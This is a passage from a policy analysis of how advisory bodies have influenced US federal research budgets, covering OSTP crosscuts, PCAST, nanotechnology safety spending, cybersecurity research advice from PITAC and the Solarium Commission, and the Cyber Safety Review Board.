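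Congress had also wanted information that policymakers could use, and the Clinton administration replaced the climate committee in 1994 partly because it had not supplied enough. Bromley's influence was limited even while the system worked. After the press credited him with bringing industrial policy into the administration, the White House chief of staff, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers and OMB's director, Richard Darman, all criticized him. Bromley's influence depended on OMB, so he could not easily fight its director, and he issued a statement disowning the idea of targeting particular industries.

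Agencies kept publishing crosscut tables after the bargaining ended. The climate crosscut appeared up to fiscal 2023, and the computing crosscut now covers AI and cybersecurity too. The tables show what agencies spent but no longer have much influence on it.

### PCAST's reports

PCAST has no part in drafting budgets, so its influence depends on the president's attention. President George H. W. Bush held its first meeting at Camp David, and President Obama met its co-chairs several times to discuss studies, sometimes before publication. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush gave it less time. President Trump appointed no members in his first term until October 2019, and the Energy Department spent $48,000 on the council in each of fiscal 2018 and 2019.

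Two PCAST reports outside nanotechnology, where the council has a separate role as a reviewer, show how much timing matters. In September 2014 PCAST recommended roughly doubling federal spending against antibiotic resistance, from about $450 million to $900 million a year, and spending a further $800 million a year to encourage companies to develop drugs. Resistance is a harm that comes from using a medical technology, though much of the money was for surveillance and better prescribing rather than research. The president's request for fiscal 2016, which followed within five months, included $1.2 billion. Congress gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) $160 million of the $264 million requested for a new programme, and gave NIH an extra $100 million for research on resistance. The CDC funding continued and was $197 million by fiscal 2023.

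This recommendation reached a budget line, but PCAST can take only part of the credit. Obama signed an executive order on antibiotic resistance and released a national strategy on the day the report came out, so the White House had already decided to act. PCAST probably had more influence on the size of the request than on the decision to act. The White House described its $1.2 billion as nearly double the previous level, which implies a starting point above $600 million. PCAST had started from $450 million, so the two were evidently counting different things.

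The other report had almost no effect. In November 2016 PCAST warned that advances in biotechnology were making deliberate biological attacks easier, and recommended a standing emergency fund of at least $2 billion. Obama had two months left in office, and the next budget request came from President Trump, who had no council to press for the fund. Congress did create a reserve fund for infectious diseases in its fiscal 2019 appropriation, but with only $50 million. Public health groups had been asking for such a fund since the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, so there is little reason to credit PCAST for it.

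In its 2020 review of White House science advice, the Congressional Research Service noted that the president's science adviser has usually chaired or co-chaired PCAST, whereas most federal advisory committees do not have an administration official as chair. Having the adviser as chair may make members less willing to criticize a president's budget, but it may also make their advice easier to act on, because the adviser can tell them what the administration would accept.

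### Should OSTP have more power over budgets?

Scientific organizations have complained for decades that OSTP has too little influence. In the early 2000s, several of their reports argued that the OSTP director should do more to set priorities and divide up the research budget. Some advocates also wanted the director to have Cabinet rank. Other experts doubted that rank would change much, because each president's relationship with a science adviser is personal.

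The Congressional Research Service's 2020 review described several options for Congress. The most far-reaching would have OSTP review the research parts of agencies' budgets before OMB receives them, and let it shift money between priorities. OSTP could then protect a small safety programme that its agency would otherwise drop. A milder option would have OSTP or the NSTC check whether agencies' requests match the research strategies those agencies have agreed to.

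The review also cautioned that agencies might resist another layer of scrutiny, that OSTP's instructions could conflict with OMB's, and that agencies might stop identifying programmes as science to avoid the scrutiny. NASA's 2006 computing figures show how easily an agency can take work out of a count. Because OSTP borrows so much of its staff from agencies, many of its reviewers would be judging their own employers' budgets.

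George Keyworth, President Reagan's first science adviser, made the classic case in 1981 for staying advisory. He told scientists that acting as their "inside lobbyist" would reduce his influence in the White House, which would hurt them too. Many scientists disliked this, but an adviser whom the budget director sees as competing for money will probably hear about decisions late.

Safety research is another reason not to give OSTP power over budgets, because the office would use it for whatever the president's priorities were that year. If OSTP had been able to move agencies' money in 2026, it would presumably have moved it toward the Genesis Mission, making it harder for agencies to keep funding interpretability research. Bromley's committees raised spending without that power because OMB took part from the start. Advisers who want a safety programme in the next budget request would do better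 to win over the OMB examiner for the relevant agency.

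## Coordinating agencies that keep their own budgets: nanotechnology

OMB and OSTP issue research guidance once a year, before agencies make their budget requests. A coordinating body can bring the same officials together throughout the year, as the National Nanotechnology Initiative has done since 2001. The initiative has never had power over its member agencies' budgets, but those agencies have reported their safety spending separately since fiscal 2005. Reported spending more than tripled by 2013 and has since fallen by more than half.

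### Who coordinates and who pays

President Clinton made nanotechnology a federal initiative in his budget request for fiscal 2001. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorized $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies: NSF, NIST, NASA, the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), the Act left out the Defense Department, NIH and other agencies that accounted for 46% of nanotechnology research in 2003. Those agencies take part in the initiative voluntarily.

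The National Nanotechnology Initiative has no research money to distribute. Each agency draws up its own nanotechnology budget, OMB reviews it with the rest of the agency's request, and the initiative's total is the sum of what agencies report. An NSTC subcommittee with members from the agencies, OSTP and OMB runs the initiative, and its working group on environmental and health implications draws up the safety priorities. In 2009 the group had members from 18 agencies, and officials from the FDA and EPA co-chaired it. According to the National Academies' *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology* (2009), the group had no budget and no authority over the agencies, so it could not ensure that they funded any particular kind of safety research.

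The Act also gave a legal basis to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which staffs the subcommittee and writes its reports. In fiscal 2013 agencies gave the office $3.0 million, about 95% of it from five contributors. They also approve its budget each year, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's supplement to the 2025 budget. Part of this money paid for outside reviews of the agencies' own work by the National Research Council, the body through which the National Academies then carried out their studies.

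### Safety spending since 2005

The table shows what agencies reported, with no correction for mislabelled projects. The Congressional Research Service compiled the figures for 2006 to 2015. The figures from 2023 onward come from the initiative's two latest budget supplements. The newer one is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

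| Fiscal year | Reported safety research | Share of all nanotechnology research | Reporting category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about $35 million | 2.9% | Environment, health and safety |
| 2006 | $37.7 million | 2.8% | Same |
| 2007 | $48.3 million | 3.4% | Same |
| 2008 | $67.9 million | 4.4% | Same |
| 2009 (without stimulus money) | $74.5 million | 4.4% | Same |
| 2010 | $90.2 million | 4.7% | Same |
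| 2011 | $88.0 million | 4.8% | Same |
| 2012 | $109.9 million | 5.9% | Same |
| 2013 | $115.1 million | 7.4% | Same name, revised categories |
| 2014 | $102.1 million | 6.5% | Same name, revised categories |
| 2015 (estimate) | $98.9 million | 6.6% | Same name, revised categories |
| 2023 | $52.9 million | 2.4% | Responsible development |
| 2024 | $53.9 million | 2.4% | Responsible development |
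| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1 million | 2.3% | Responsible development |
| 2026 (request) | $15.5 million | 1.1% | Responsible development |

The series breaks twice. In 2014 the subcommittee cut its eight spending categories to five, and the new categories apply to the figures from 2013. One of them covers "signature initiatives", joint programmes on subjects such as solar energy and sensors. Safety work within these programmes now counts there, so the safety figures from 2013 may leave out research that earlier ones would have included.

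Safety's share also jumped in 2013, but mainly because the Defense Department's reported nanotechnology research dropped from $426 million to $170 million. If the total had stayed at its 2012 level, the share would have been 6.2% instead of 7.4%.

The second break is the switch to "responsible development", a category that covers ethical and social questions as well as toxicity. The figure is about half what it was in 2015, even though a wider category should have raised it. Some of the drop may still be due to counting, because officials find it harder to decide what is nanotechnology now that so much ordinary research uses it.

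Spending at two agencies offers a rough check, because nearly all their nanotechnology research concerns safety and a change of category hardly affects their totals. EPA's total fell from $17.7 million in 2010 to an estimated $2.8 million in 2025, which looks like a real decline. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies workplace hazards, reported $8.5 million in 2010, $11.0 million in 2015 and an estimated $8.0 million in 2025.

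### Pressure from outside, 2004 to 2008

In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a widely read report on nanotechnology. They found little evidence about the toxicity of manufactured nanoparticles and recommended a research centre to produce more. The same year, OMB and OSTP told American agencies to place "a high priority on research on human health and environmental issues" in nanotechnology. Agencies could first act on this guidance in their requests for fiscal 2006, but reported safety spending rose by less than $3 million that year and its share of the total did not grow.

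The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a group at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, then began checking the official figures. It counted only projects highly relevant to the risks of nanomaterials and found about $13 million in spending for 2006, roughly a third of what the government reported. European Union countries had spent nearly $24 million on similar work, according to Nanowerk (2008). GAO accepted far more of the official total because it asked only whether a project was mainly about safety, whereas the Wilson Center group also asked how directly the project addressed the risk. Both counts are defensible, but the lower one was more useful to people who wanted a bigger budget.

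Maynard (2008), chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, told Congress that at least 10% of federal nanotechnology research money should go to safety, which is $150 million a year according to Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology*. He also wanted a strategy that named a lead agency for each question and set out when regulators needed the answer. David Rejeski, the project's director, wanted the money to go to agencies that regulate products or support regulators, according to the project's *Federal Research Plan to Determine Nanotech Risks Fails to Deliver*. The president's budget request for 2009 instead allotted more than 40% of the safety money to NSF.

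Congress was also impatient. In March 2006 the administration told the House Science Committee (renamed the Committee on Science and Technology in 2007) that a ranked plan for safety research would be ready that spring. The committee's briefing paper for a hearing, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), reports that the list released in September had no ranking, and that the strategy of February 2008 had no timetable and no funding levels by topic or agency. Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research takes slow step forward* quotes the ethicist Patrick Lin as saying that one of the early documents lacked "a budget, a timeline, and a strategy".

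At a hearing in October 2007, every witness agreed that safety research mattered. Officials said the planning process worked well, but the outside groups all asked for changes to it and a higher priority for safety. In supplementary testimony, the Environmental Defense Fund (2007) blamed the initiative's lack of direction on its structure. It denied wanting a research "czar" or a safety programme cut off from other nanotechnology research, and said officials had wrongly attributed those aims to the critics.

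### The minimum share

In April 2008 the House Committee on Science and Technology held a hearing on a draft bill that would have reserved part of the initiative's budget for safety. Bart Gordon, the chairman, asked witnesses whether such a set-aside would be beneficial, according to his statement on the committee's website.

The 2003 Act requires an outside panel to review the initiative regularly, and Presidents Bush and Obama both gave this job to PCAST. In its April 2008 assessment, the council called proposals to reserve a fixed percentage for safety research or create a separate safety office "misguided" because they might draw money away from research on both useful applications and risk. This concern was reasonable because some research, such as NIH's work on drug delivery, serves both purposes, and a rule that rewards agencies for keeping the two apart could discourage it.

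The idea also had practical problems. There was no central fund from which Congress could reserve a share, so it would have had to decide which agencies should pay. For 2009 the Defense and Energy Departments planned $742 million of nanotechnology research between them, nearly half of the total, and only $4.8 million of that was for safety. If those two departments had kept to their plans, the other agencies would have had to spend almost a fifth of their nanotechnology money on safety to bring the whole initiative to 10%. The 2003 Act did not cover the Defense Department. Congress would also have needed a strict definition of safety research, because otherwise the easiest way for agencies to comply would have been to relabel other research as safety.

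The bill that the committee approved in May instead made a senior White House official responsible for a safety research plan specifying a timetable and the funding needed for each objective and agency, Nanowerk reported. The House passed it by 407 votes to 6 in June, and the Environmental Defense Fund welcomed the vote in *House Amends Nano Law to Strengthen Focus on Health, Environmental Risks* (2008).

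The Senate never voted on the House bill. A Senate bill of July 2008 would have had an advisory panel recommend a level of safety funding (Bergeson, 2008, *Bill to Reauthorize NNI Introduced in Senate*), but it did not become law either. The House passed much the same provisions again in 2009. In 2010 it put them into a larger science bill that would have given an associate director of OSTP oversight of "budget prioritization" for nanotechnology safety research. The Senate's version of that bill, which became law, left nanotechnology out. The votes in the House suggest that the costed plan faced little opposition, so it probably failed because too few senators cared about it.

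### The National Research Council's reviews

The coordination office asked the National Research Council to examine the 2008 strategy. The council's committee reported in December 2008 that the document "does not describe a strategy for nano-risk research". It found no clear objectives, no way to measure progress and no estimate of the resources needed, and it judged that agencies were spending far less on safety than they claimed. The committee said plans written by agencies tend to turn out this way because officials have an interest in justifying their current work, so they ask what research they can do with what they have rather than what research is needed.

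In *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office thanked the council but said that implementation plans and milestones were for the agencies to set. The office had little choice, since it had no power to set them itself.

OSTP then named a coordinator within the office for safety research, and in 2011 the agencies published a new strategy after consulting industry, universities and advocacy groups. The strategy set goals for measurement, human exposure, human health, the environment and risk management. GAO found that it still did not adequately estimate the cost.

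A second committee, working at EPA's request, thought this was not enough. In the National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012), it concluded that progress would be "severely limited" unless somebody had the management and budget authority to direct safety research across all the agencies. It saw the new coordinator's job as mostly a more formal version of what the working group already did. The committee also wanted to separate the budgets and managers responsible for promoting nanotechnology from those responsible for assessing its risks, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell noted.

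The committee also described two cases in which coordination had worked. In 1987 EPA and the Energy Department ended a dispute over research on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, by signing an agreement that gave EPA monitoring and ways to reduce exposure and left the basic science to the Energy Department. After EPA set a new standard for fine particles in the air in 1997, agencies planned their research through a working group that EPA chaired, and a National Research Council committee monitored their progress for six years. In both cases EPA clearly led and had a programme or a standard that needed the results, whereas nanotechnology involved about twenty agencies with none in the lead.

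A third committee made the same argument in 2013. *Wanted* (Kramer, 2013) reports that the committee called for one agency to have management responsibility and budget authority for safety research, but did not say which. Neither Congress nor any president has acted on this, and each agency still sets its own nanotechnology budget in consultation with OMB, OSTP and Congress.

### Officials who could not commit their agencies

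PCAST thought part of the problem was who attended the meetings, and in 2010 and 2012 it recommended that every agency send senior officials with the authority to make decisions. In its 2013 general review of the initiative, the National Research Council raised the same concern about representatives' standing within their agencies and their ability to influence budgets, but acknowledged that people with more authority may have less time for coordination.

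If the working group agrees that agencies need better ways to measure nanoparticles in workplace air, each representative takes this priority back to an agency whose head and budget office were not at the meeting and made no commitment. There it competes with everything else the agency wants to do. If it loses, the representative can only report this to the group, which has no power to change the decision. As a result, PCAST found in 2012 "no clear connection" between the goals of the initiative's strategic plan and those of individual agencies. It asked each agency to write its own plan for carrying out the strategy.

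The officials on the subcommittee were the ones stronger coordination would have constrained. They classified PCAST's 2010 management recommendations as "unlikely or not needed" and replied that agencies choose their own representatives. They also refused to give the coordination office a fixed 0.3% of nanotechnology funding, which would have raised the office's 2011 budget from $2.9 million to $5.5 million.

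The agencies were more willing to follow advice to spend money they already wanted to spend. In 2010 PCAST had also asked them to double their funding for research on manufacturing with nanomaterials within five years, and the subcommittee reported that they were on track. Funding at the five agencies concerned rose from $46.8 million in 2008 to $101.5 million in 2012. But funding for the whole manufacturing category had already grown from $47 million to $85 million by fiscal 2010, and Congress had set that year's budget before PCAST reported in March. PCAST was therefore largely recommending an increase that was already under way.

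### Britain declines a research centre

The British government commissioned the academies' 2004 report and received a more specific recommendation than any given to American agencies at the time. The academies recommended a dedicated centre to study the toxicity of manufactured nanoparticles, how people are exposed to them and how long they persist in the environment. The centre would have cost about £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

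In February 2005 the government declined, preferring to let scientists apply to the research councils in the usual way. It set up a group of departments and funders, led by the environment department, to coordinate the work. The group listed 19 research objectives.

The government had also promised an independent check on its progress. In March 2007 the Council for Science and Technology, an expert committee that advises the prime minister, found that over the previous five years the government had spent an average of only about £600,000 a year on studying the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. This was about a tenth of what the academies had proposed for the centre. The council criticized the government for relying on scientists' own proposals and called for a centrally directed programme. Research councils choose projects largely for their scientific interest, and routine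 toxicity tests on common materials seldom compete well on that basis.

Even by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' strict count, American agencies were spending roughly ten times as much, in an economy about five times as large. Both countries had a coordinating group and a list of research needs. The United States also had EPA and the occupational safety institute, which had their own reasons to study hazards, and a House committee that kept asking about the subject.

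### Why spending rose and then fell

Growth in the initiative's total funding cannot explain the rise in American safety research funding, because safety research's share of the total also rose. Between 2010 and 2013, the total fell by 19% while reported safety research funding rose by 28%.

The reported figure grew fastest in fiscal 2007 and 2008, rising 80% in two years. The working group's strategy of February 2008 came too late to shape most of that increase, though its members may have acted on its priorities before publishing it. But in the same years, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies made its first counts and interest in Congress grew. The American Institute of Physics counted five committee hearings on nanotechnology in the seven months before the House bill.

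The best evidence for coordination comes from the 2009 request, which proposed raising NIST's spending on safety research from $0.8 million to $12.8 million. NIST regulates nothing and had little reason of its own to expand this work, but regulators cannot set limits on particles that nobody can measure. The working group had made measurement one of its five categories of research need in 2006, and the White House memorandum for fiscal 2009 told agencies to support risk research consistent with that list. The 2004 memorandum had no such list to cite. The working group probably helped decide where the money went, while pressure from the White House, Congress and advocacy groups made the money easier to get.

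Coordination continued after funding began to fall. The subcommittee, the working group and the coordination office still exist, and in 2024 the agencies finished updating their 2011 safety strategy. Outside reviewers had meanwhile turned to other subjects. PCAST's 2014 review was mostly about turning research into products, and none of the three recommendations in its 2023 review was about safety research. The National Academies' 2025 review dealt with laboratories and instruments and suggested renaming the initiative the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure".

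A more favourable explanation is that scientists had answered many of the early questions, so agencies needed less safety research and critics had less to complain about. The spending figures don't rule this out, but the latest proposed cut to safety research was much deeper than the cut to nanotechnology as a whole. For fiscal 2026 the president requested about a third less than in 2025 for all nanotechnology and about two-thirds less for responsible development, with nothing for the occupational safety institute's work. The National Science and Technology Council published the breakdown in April 2026, after President Trump had signed that year's science appropriation, too late for anyone to use it in arguing with Congress over NSF's or NIST's share of the cut.

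## Getting legislators to carry the recommendations: cybersecurity

The House twice voted for a costed plan for nanotechnology safety research, but it didn't become law because too few senators cared about it. In 2005 a committee of computing experts, with no allies in Congress, asked the president for a specific sum for cybersecurity research. In 2020 a cybersecurity commission that included four members of Congress gave legislators finished bill text. Congress enacted much of what the commission wanted, but very little of that was money for security research.

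### The 2005 request for $90 million

The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC) had 24 members, mostly from computing companies and universities. OSTP's director asked them to examine the government's cybersecurity research, and after almost a year they produced *Cyber Security: A Crisis of Prioritization* (2005).

PITAC's members thought the government was paying for the wrong kind of research. Most of the money went to short-term work for the military and intelligence agencies. Much of that work was classified, so companies that made ordinary software could not use it. PITAC estimated that only 10 to 25% of federal cybersecurity research in fiscal 2004 was fundamental research for civilian use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put "very little, if any" of its cybersecurity money into fundamental work. The National Security Agency spent about $50 million, of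 which $3 million went to universities. The Department of Homeland Security spent $1.5 million of its roughly $1 billion science and technology budget on long-term cybersecurity research. Companies were unlikely to fill the gap, because few customers would pay extra for security.

PITAC recommended that NSF spend an extra $90 million a year, a figure it based on the proposals NSF was turning away. In fiscal 2004 NSF's main cybersecurity programme received 390 proposals and funded 32 (8%), at a cost of $31 million. That success rate was about a third of NSF's usual one. Reviewers thought at least a quarter of the proposals deserved money, and most of the funded projects got much less than they had asked for. Properly funding three times as many projects would take about four times the budget. The calculation shows how much good work NSF was rejecting, but it doesn't estimate how much the research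 would improve security.

PITAC also wanted DARPA and Homeland Security to spend "substantially" more, but it gave no sums, so only the NSF request can be checked. It asked NSF not to take the money from other computing research, where grant success rates were already well below the agency's average. This was fair to other computer scientists, but it meant that NSF needed a larger total budget or had to cut funding for some other science.

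### A good number at a bad time

The members sent their report to President Bush on February 28, 2005, three weeks after his fiscal 2006 request went to Congress. They had reviewed draft findings the previous November, while OMB was still settling that request. Congress had given NSF $5.47 billion for fiscal 2005, over $60 million less than the year before and $227 million less than the president wanted, according to Nextgov's *Advisory panel recommends more federal R&D spending* (2005).

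Congress had already endorsed the idea in 2002, when it authorized about $900 million over five years for cybersecurity research and training at NSF and NIST, an average of $180 million a year. The two agencies together spent about $86 million in fiscal 2004. PITAC therefore needed appropriators to fund the research rather than another law authorizing it, but it had no appropriators among its members.

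The committee's presidential mandate expired on June 1, 2005, three months after the report, and Bush did not renew it. In September he gave its duties to PCAST. Congress had provided for the committee in a 1991 law, but that did not oblige the president to keep the same experts. Agencies were then starting on their requests for fiscal 2007, the first budget the report could have influenced from the beginning, and the committee's former members no longer had any official standing to press for its recommendations.

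PITAC had more success with a recommendation that took nothing from anyone's budget. It wanted the agencies to move their working group on cybersecurity research into the government's wider programme for coordinating computing research, and they largely did. The agencies then wrote a joint federal research plan, which *The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (Figliola, 2006) listed among recent developments for Congress.

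NSF funded new university centres in these years, including TRUST, where several universities and companies worked together to design more secure systems. NITRD, the computing programme, highlighted TRUST for fiscal 2009, but NSF had announced it in April 2005, so the competition for it must have begun before PITAC reported.

### A commission built to pass laws

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defence act for fiscal 2019 and asked it for a strategy to protect the country from serious cyberattacks. Of the 14 commissioners, four were serving members of Congress, four were senior officials and six came from outside government. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, co-chaired it.

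The commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020, and by that summer its staff had turned more than 50 proposals into bill text. Legislators who liked one could introduce it without drafting it themselves. King, Gallagher and Representative Jim Langevin also sat on the armed services committees, which write the annual defence authorization. Congress has passed that bill every year since 1961, so members try to attach measures to it that would probably fail as separate bills.

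Legislators on a commission may simply recommend what they already favour. Langevin had tried for about a decade, without success, to create a Senate-confirmed White House cybersecurity chief, and the Trump administration opposed the idea in 2020. Congress nevertheless established the post of national cyber director within ten months of the commission's report, probably because the commission backed it.

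The same defence act required the commission to report every year on the status of its recommendations. It closed as a government body in late 2021, and its staff continued as a non-profit project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, as CPO Magazine reported.

### What Congress enacted, and what it paid for

*2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) is the fifth of these yearly counts. Montgomery had been the commission's executive director, so he was evaluating his own work. The number of original recommendations they counted as fully implemented rose from 18 in 2021 to 25 in 2022, 33 in 2023 and 39 in 2024, then fell to 29 in 2025.

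A recommendation counts as implemented, even without funding, if Congress has put it into law, the president has issued an order or someone has taken "other definitive action". The table divides some of the main laws that Ma and Montgomery credit into those that created offices and duties and those that provided research money. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that defends civilian networks.

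| Law | Offices, powers and duties | Research money |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2021 | National cyber director; subpoena power for CISA; joint planning with companies; a national exercise every two years | None, because the act cannot appropriate |
| Infrastructure act, 2021 | Emergency response fund; grants to states and localities | Some, through Homeland Security, toward centres for testing critical technologies |
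| Defence act for fiscal 2022 | Voluntary monitoring of infrastructure networks; more military cooperation with companies | None, because the act cannot appropriate |
| Incident reporting act, 2022 | Infrastructure operators must report attacks | None |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | Support for technology supply chains | Appropriations for semiconductors and communications technology; mostly authorizations for other science |

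The commission's choice of bill largely explains the right-hand column, because the defence act authorizes programmes but does not fund them. The commissioners had excellent access to the committees that write the act, but a research programme has to compete for money every year in the appropriators' separate bills.

Few of the 82 recommendations were about research. One was to provide steady funding for emerging technologies in general. Ma and Montgomery credit Congress with doing so until 2025, when the Trump administration froze $2.2 billion in research funds. Another was to increase support for NIST's security work. Ma and Montgomery note that appropriators rejected a proposed cut to NIST for fiscal 2026 and raised the agency's funding, but not the funding for its laboratories.

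They also mention $550 million in awards that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 under the CHIPS and Science Act. That money was for research and commercialization in information and communications technology, a much wider field than security. Another sum is the extra $117 million that US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, sought in fiscal 2026 for research and development on data and sensors. PITAC had complained in 2005 that military work was crowding out civilian research.

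### The reversals since 2025

Ma and Montgomery call the drop from 39 to 29 unprecedented, but they still slightly overstate the progress made. They write that more than three-quarters of the 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, are implemented or nearly so, but their own counts total 79, or 68%.

Some of the losses came from decisions that a president or agency head could reverse alone. President Trump removed rules requiring federal contractors to document the security of their software. The director of national intelligence announced the closure of a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats. The Federal Communications Commission paused a security label for smart devices.

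Writing a recommendation into law protected it only partly. Congress had made the State Department's cyber bureau permanent in 2022, but the bureau had lost staff and money and had no ambassador, so Ma and Montgomery downgraded the recommendation to partly implemented. CISA lost nearly a third of its workforce. Its joint planning office still exists, as the 2021 act requires, but no longer has enough people to bring in hundreds of companies waiting to join.

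Congress has protected CISA's budget better than its staff. For fiscal 2026, the White House sought to cut the budget by roughly $490 million, and legislators reduced the cut to between $130 million and $300 million. The administration then proposed a cut of about $707 million for 2027, Government Executive (2026) reported.

### Research spending from 2004 to 2026

When PITAC began its work, the government published no separate cross-agency figure for cybersecurity research, so the members had to ask agencies for numbers. For DARPA they got only a range of $40 million to $150 million. These numbers are still the best baseline for that period. The later figures in the table come from the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), which combines cybersecurity with privacy. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and the second column adjusts the 2004 figures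 for consumer prices.

| Agency | 2004 | 2004, in 2024 dollars | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 76 | 126 | 121 | 110 | 32 |
| DARPA | 40–150 | 67–249 | 185 | 262 | 196 |
| NIST | 10 | 16 | 93 | 84 | 82 |
| Homeland Security | 18 | 30 | 24 | 36 | 37 |
| All reporting agencies | no comparable total | no comparable total | 746 | 834 | 503 |

NSF spent about as much on cybersecurity in 2024 as in 2004, after inflation. The 2004 figure of $76 million includes some programme costs other than research projects, which received $58 million. Measured against the $58 million, real spending grew by only about a quarter. If NSF had received the $90 million increase PITAC asked for on top of the $58 million, it would have had about $246 million in 2024 dollars, twice what it spent. PITAC may have had some effect in the years between, but it did not produce a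 lasting increase close to the size it requested.

NIST's spending grew almost sixfold. Presidents and Congress have repeatedly assigned NIST to write security standards, so it could request money for work that a law or executive order required. Part of the growth may also come from changes in what NIST counts. Homeland Security, which PITAC had singled out along with DARPA, spent slightly less in 2024 than in 2004 after adjusting for inflation.

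The cut proposed for 2026 would have fallen hardest on the work PITAC cared about, reducing NSF's cybersecurity research by 71%, compared with 25% for its research in the crosscut's AI category. The National Science and Technology Council attributes the reductions across the crosscut partly to efficiency savings. It also notes that agencies tend to spend more on priority subjects than they request, but that tendency cannot explain why the proposal cut security so much more than AI at the same agency.

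Congress rejected the overall cuts and gave NSF far more for 2026 than the president requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* found that all five agencies it covered received more than the request. NSF then had to decide how much to spend on security.

The crosscut also leaves out some of what the government spends on securing AI. NITRD tells agencies to report research on security flaws peculiar to AI systems under AI, and research that uses AI to defend networks under cybersecurity.

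### Attacks or advice?

The timing of the Solarium Commission's biggest success makes it fairly easy to distinguish the effect of its advice from that of serious attacks, which could also explain what Congress did. Both chambers had passed the defence act for fiscal 2021 by December 11, 2020. Two days later, the public learned of the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian spies had entered federal agencies through a routine software update. Congress still had to override President Trump's veto, but the commission's provisions were already in the bill.

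Money followed attacks more closely than it followed recommendations. In March 2021, three months after the SolarWinds hack came to light, Congress gave CISA an extra $650 million. The infrastructure act, with its grants for states and localities, passed that November, six months after criminals forced the operator of the Colonial fuel pipeline to shut it down. Similarly, President Bush launched a large cybersecurity initiative, which included research, in January 2008, after a series of intrusions into federal networks and nearly three years after PITAC reported.

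Most of this money paid for defending networks, and research spending did not reliably rise with it. Reported research spending grew by $88 million between 2024 and 2025, but DARPA and the government's health research agency ARPA-H together added $131 million, so the other agencies' combined spending fell. In 2024, soon after a ransomware attack disrupted medical payments across the country, ARPA-H began a programme to protect hospitals. The attack may well have helped prompt the programme. More than half of the net increase was for work that agencies also classed as relevant to AI, and none of it went to NSF.

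A severe attack does not guarantee an increase in research funding. In late 2024 the public learned that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into major American telephone companies, yet the president's next budget request would have cut cybersecurity research by 40%. Attacks seem to explain when Congress spends money on defence, and the commission's bill text helps explain the form of that spending. Neither explains much of the research budget, which followed the priorities of individual agencies and the White House.

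### Compared with other commissions

In Tama's study of 55 national security commissions, the government fully adopted 31% of the most prominent recommendations within two years when no crisis had prompted the commission. The Solarium Commission belongs in this group because Congress created it in 2018 without a particular disaster to respond to. In its 2022 review, about two and a half years after its report, the commission counted 30% of its recommendations as fully implemented and 28% as nearing implementation.

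That is close to the average for full adoption, although the commission was designed to do much better. The comparison is rough because Tama looked only at each commission's most prominent recommendations, whereas the Solarium count covers all 82, including minor, little-noticed ones. The Solarium staff were also assessing their own commission, while Tama was an outsider. Still, 25 enacted recommendations is a lot of legislation, so the commission's design may have helped more with the number of measures than with the proportion.

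Tama expected commissions to have more effect when the executive branch set them up. The Solarium Commission depended on Congress and did about as well as other commissions that lacked a crisis, which suggests that sympathetic legislators can partly make up for that disadvantage. But a two-year window would have missed both the later gains and the reversals of 2025. Tama's comparison doesn't cover PITAC, which was a standing committee rather than a temporary commission.

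### The Cyber Safety Review Board

After the SolarWinds hack, President Biden ordered Homeland Security to set up a board that would investigate major cyberattacks, much as safety investigators study plane crashes. The Cyber Safety Review Board started work in 2022 with 15 members from government and industry. It had no money to give out and could not compel companies to provide evidence.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's influence came from publishing its findings. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email, and it called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft then expanded its security programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board could therefore change what a private company did without changing a public budget, but this was not a way to fund independent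 research.

In 2023, the Biden administration asked Congress to establish the Cyber Safety Review Board in law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not. On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of its advisory committees, which required no vote in Congress, removing the board's members while they were still investigating the Salt Typhoon attack. Congress therefore took up the 2026 budget without an independent account of the attack from the board.

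Homeland Security later abolished another advisory council, which had given companies legal protection to discuss threats with the government. Ma and Montgomery report that infrastructure operators have since shared less information because they fear that sensitive company data might become public. They could publish that criticism because the Solarium Commission's staff had left government in 2021, and no department could dismiss them.

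## Writing a fixed share or a duty to reply into law

The Solarium Commission won new offices and duties from Congress but little research money. In two other fields, Congress has given advice more force by setting a minimum share of the human genetics budget for ethical and legal research, and by requiring the energy secretary to respond publicly to a nuclear safety board's recommendations by a deadline.

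### A promise at a press conference

The Human Genome Project was the international effort, from 1990 to 2003, to map and sequence human DNA. NIH and the Energy Department shared the American part. In October 1988 James Watson, the new head of the NIH side, announced at a press conference that some of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. He later told the Academy of Achievement that he had promised 3% "without thinking" and that it was probably the wisest thing he had done in a decade.

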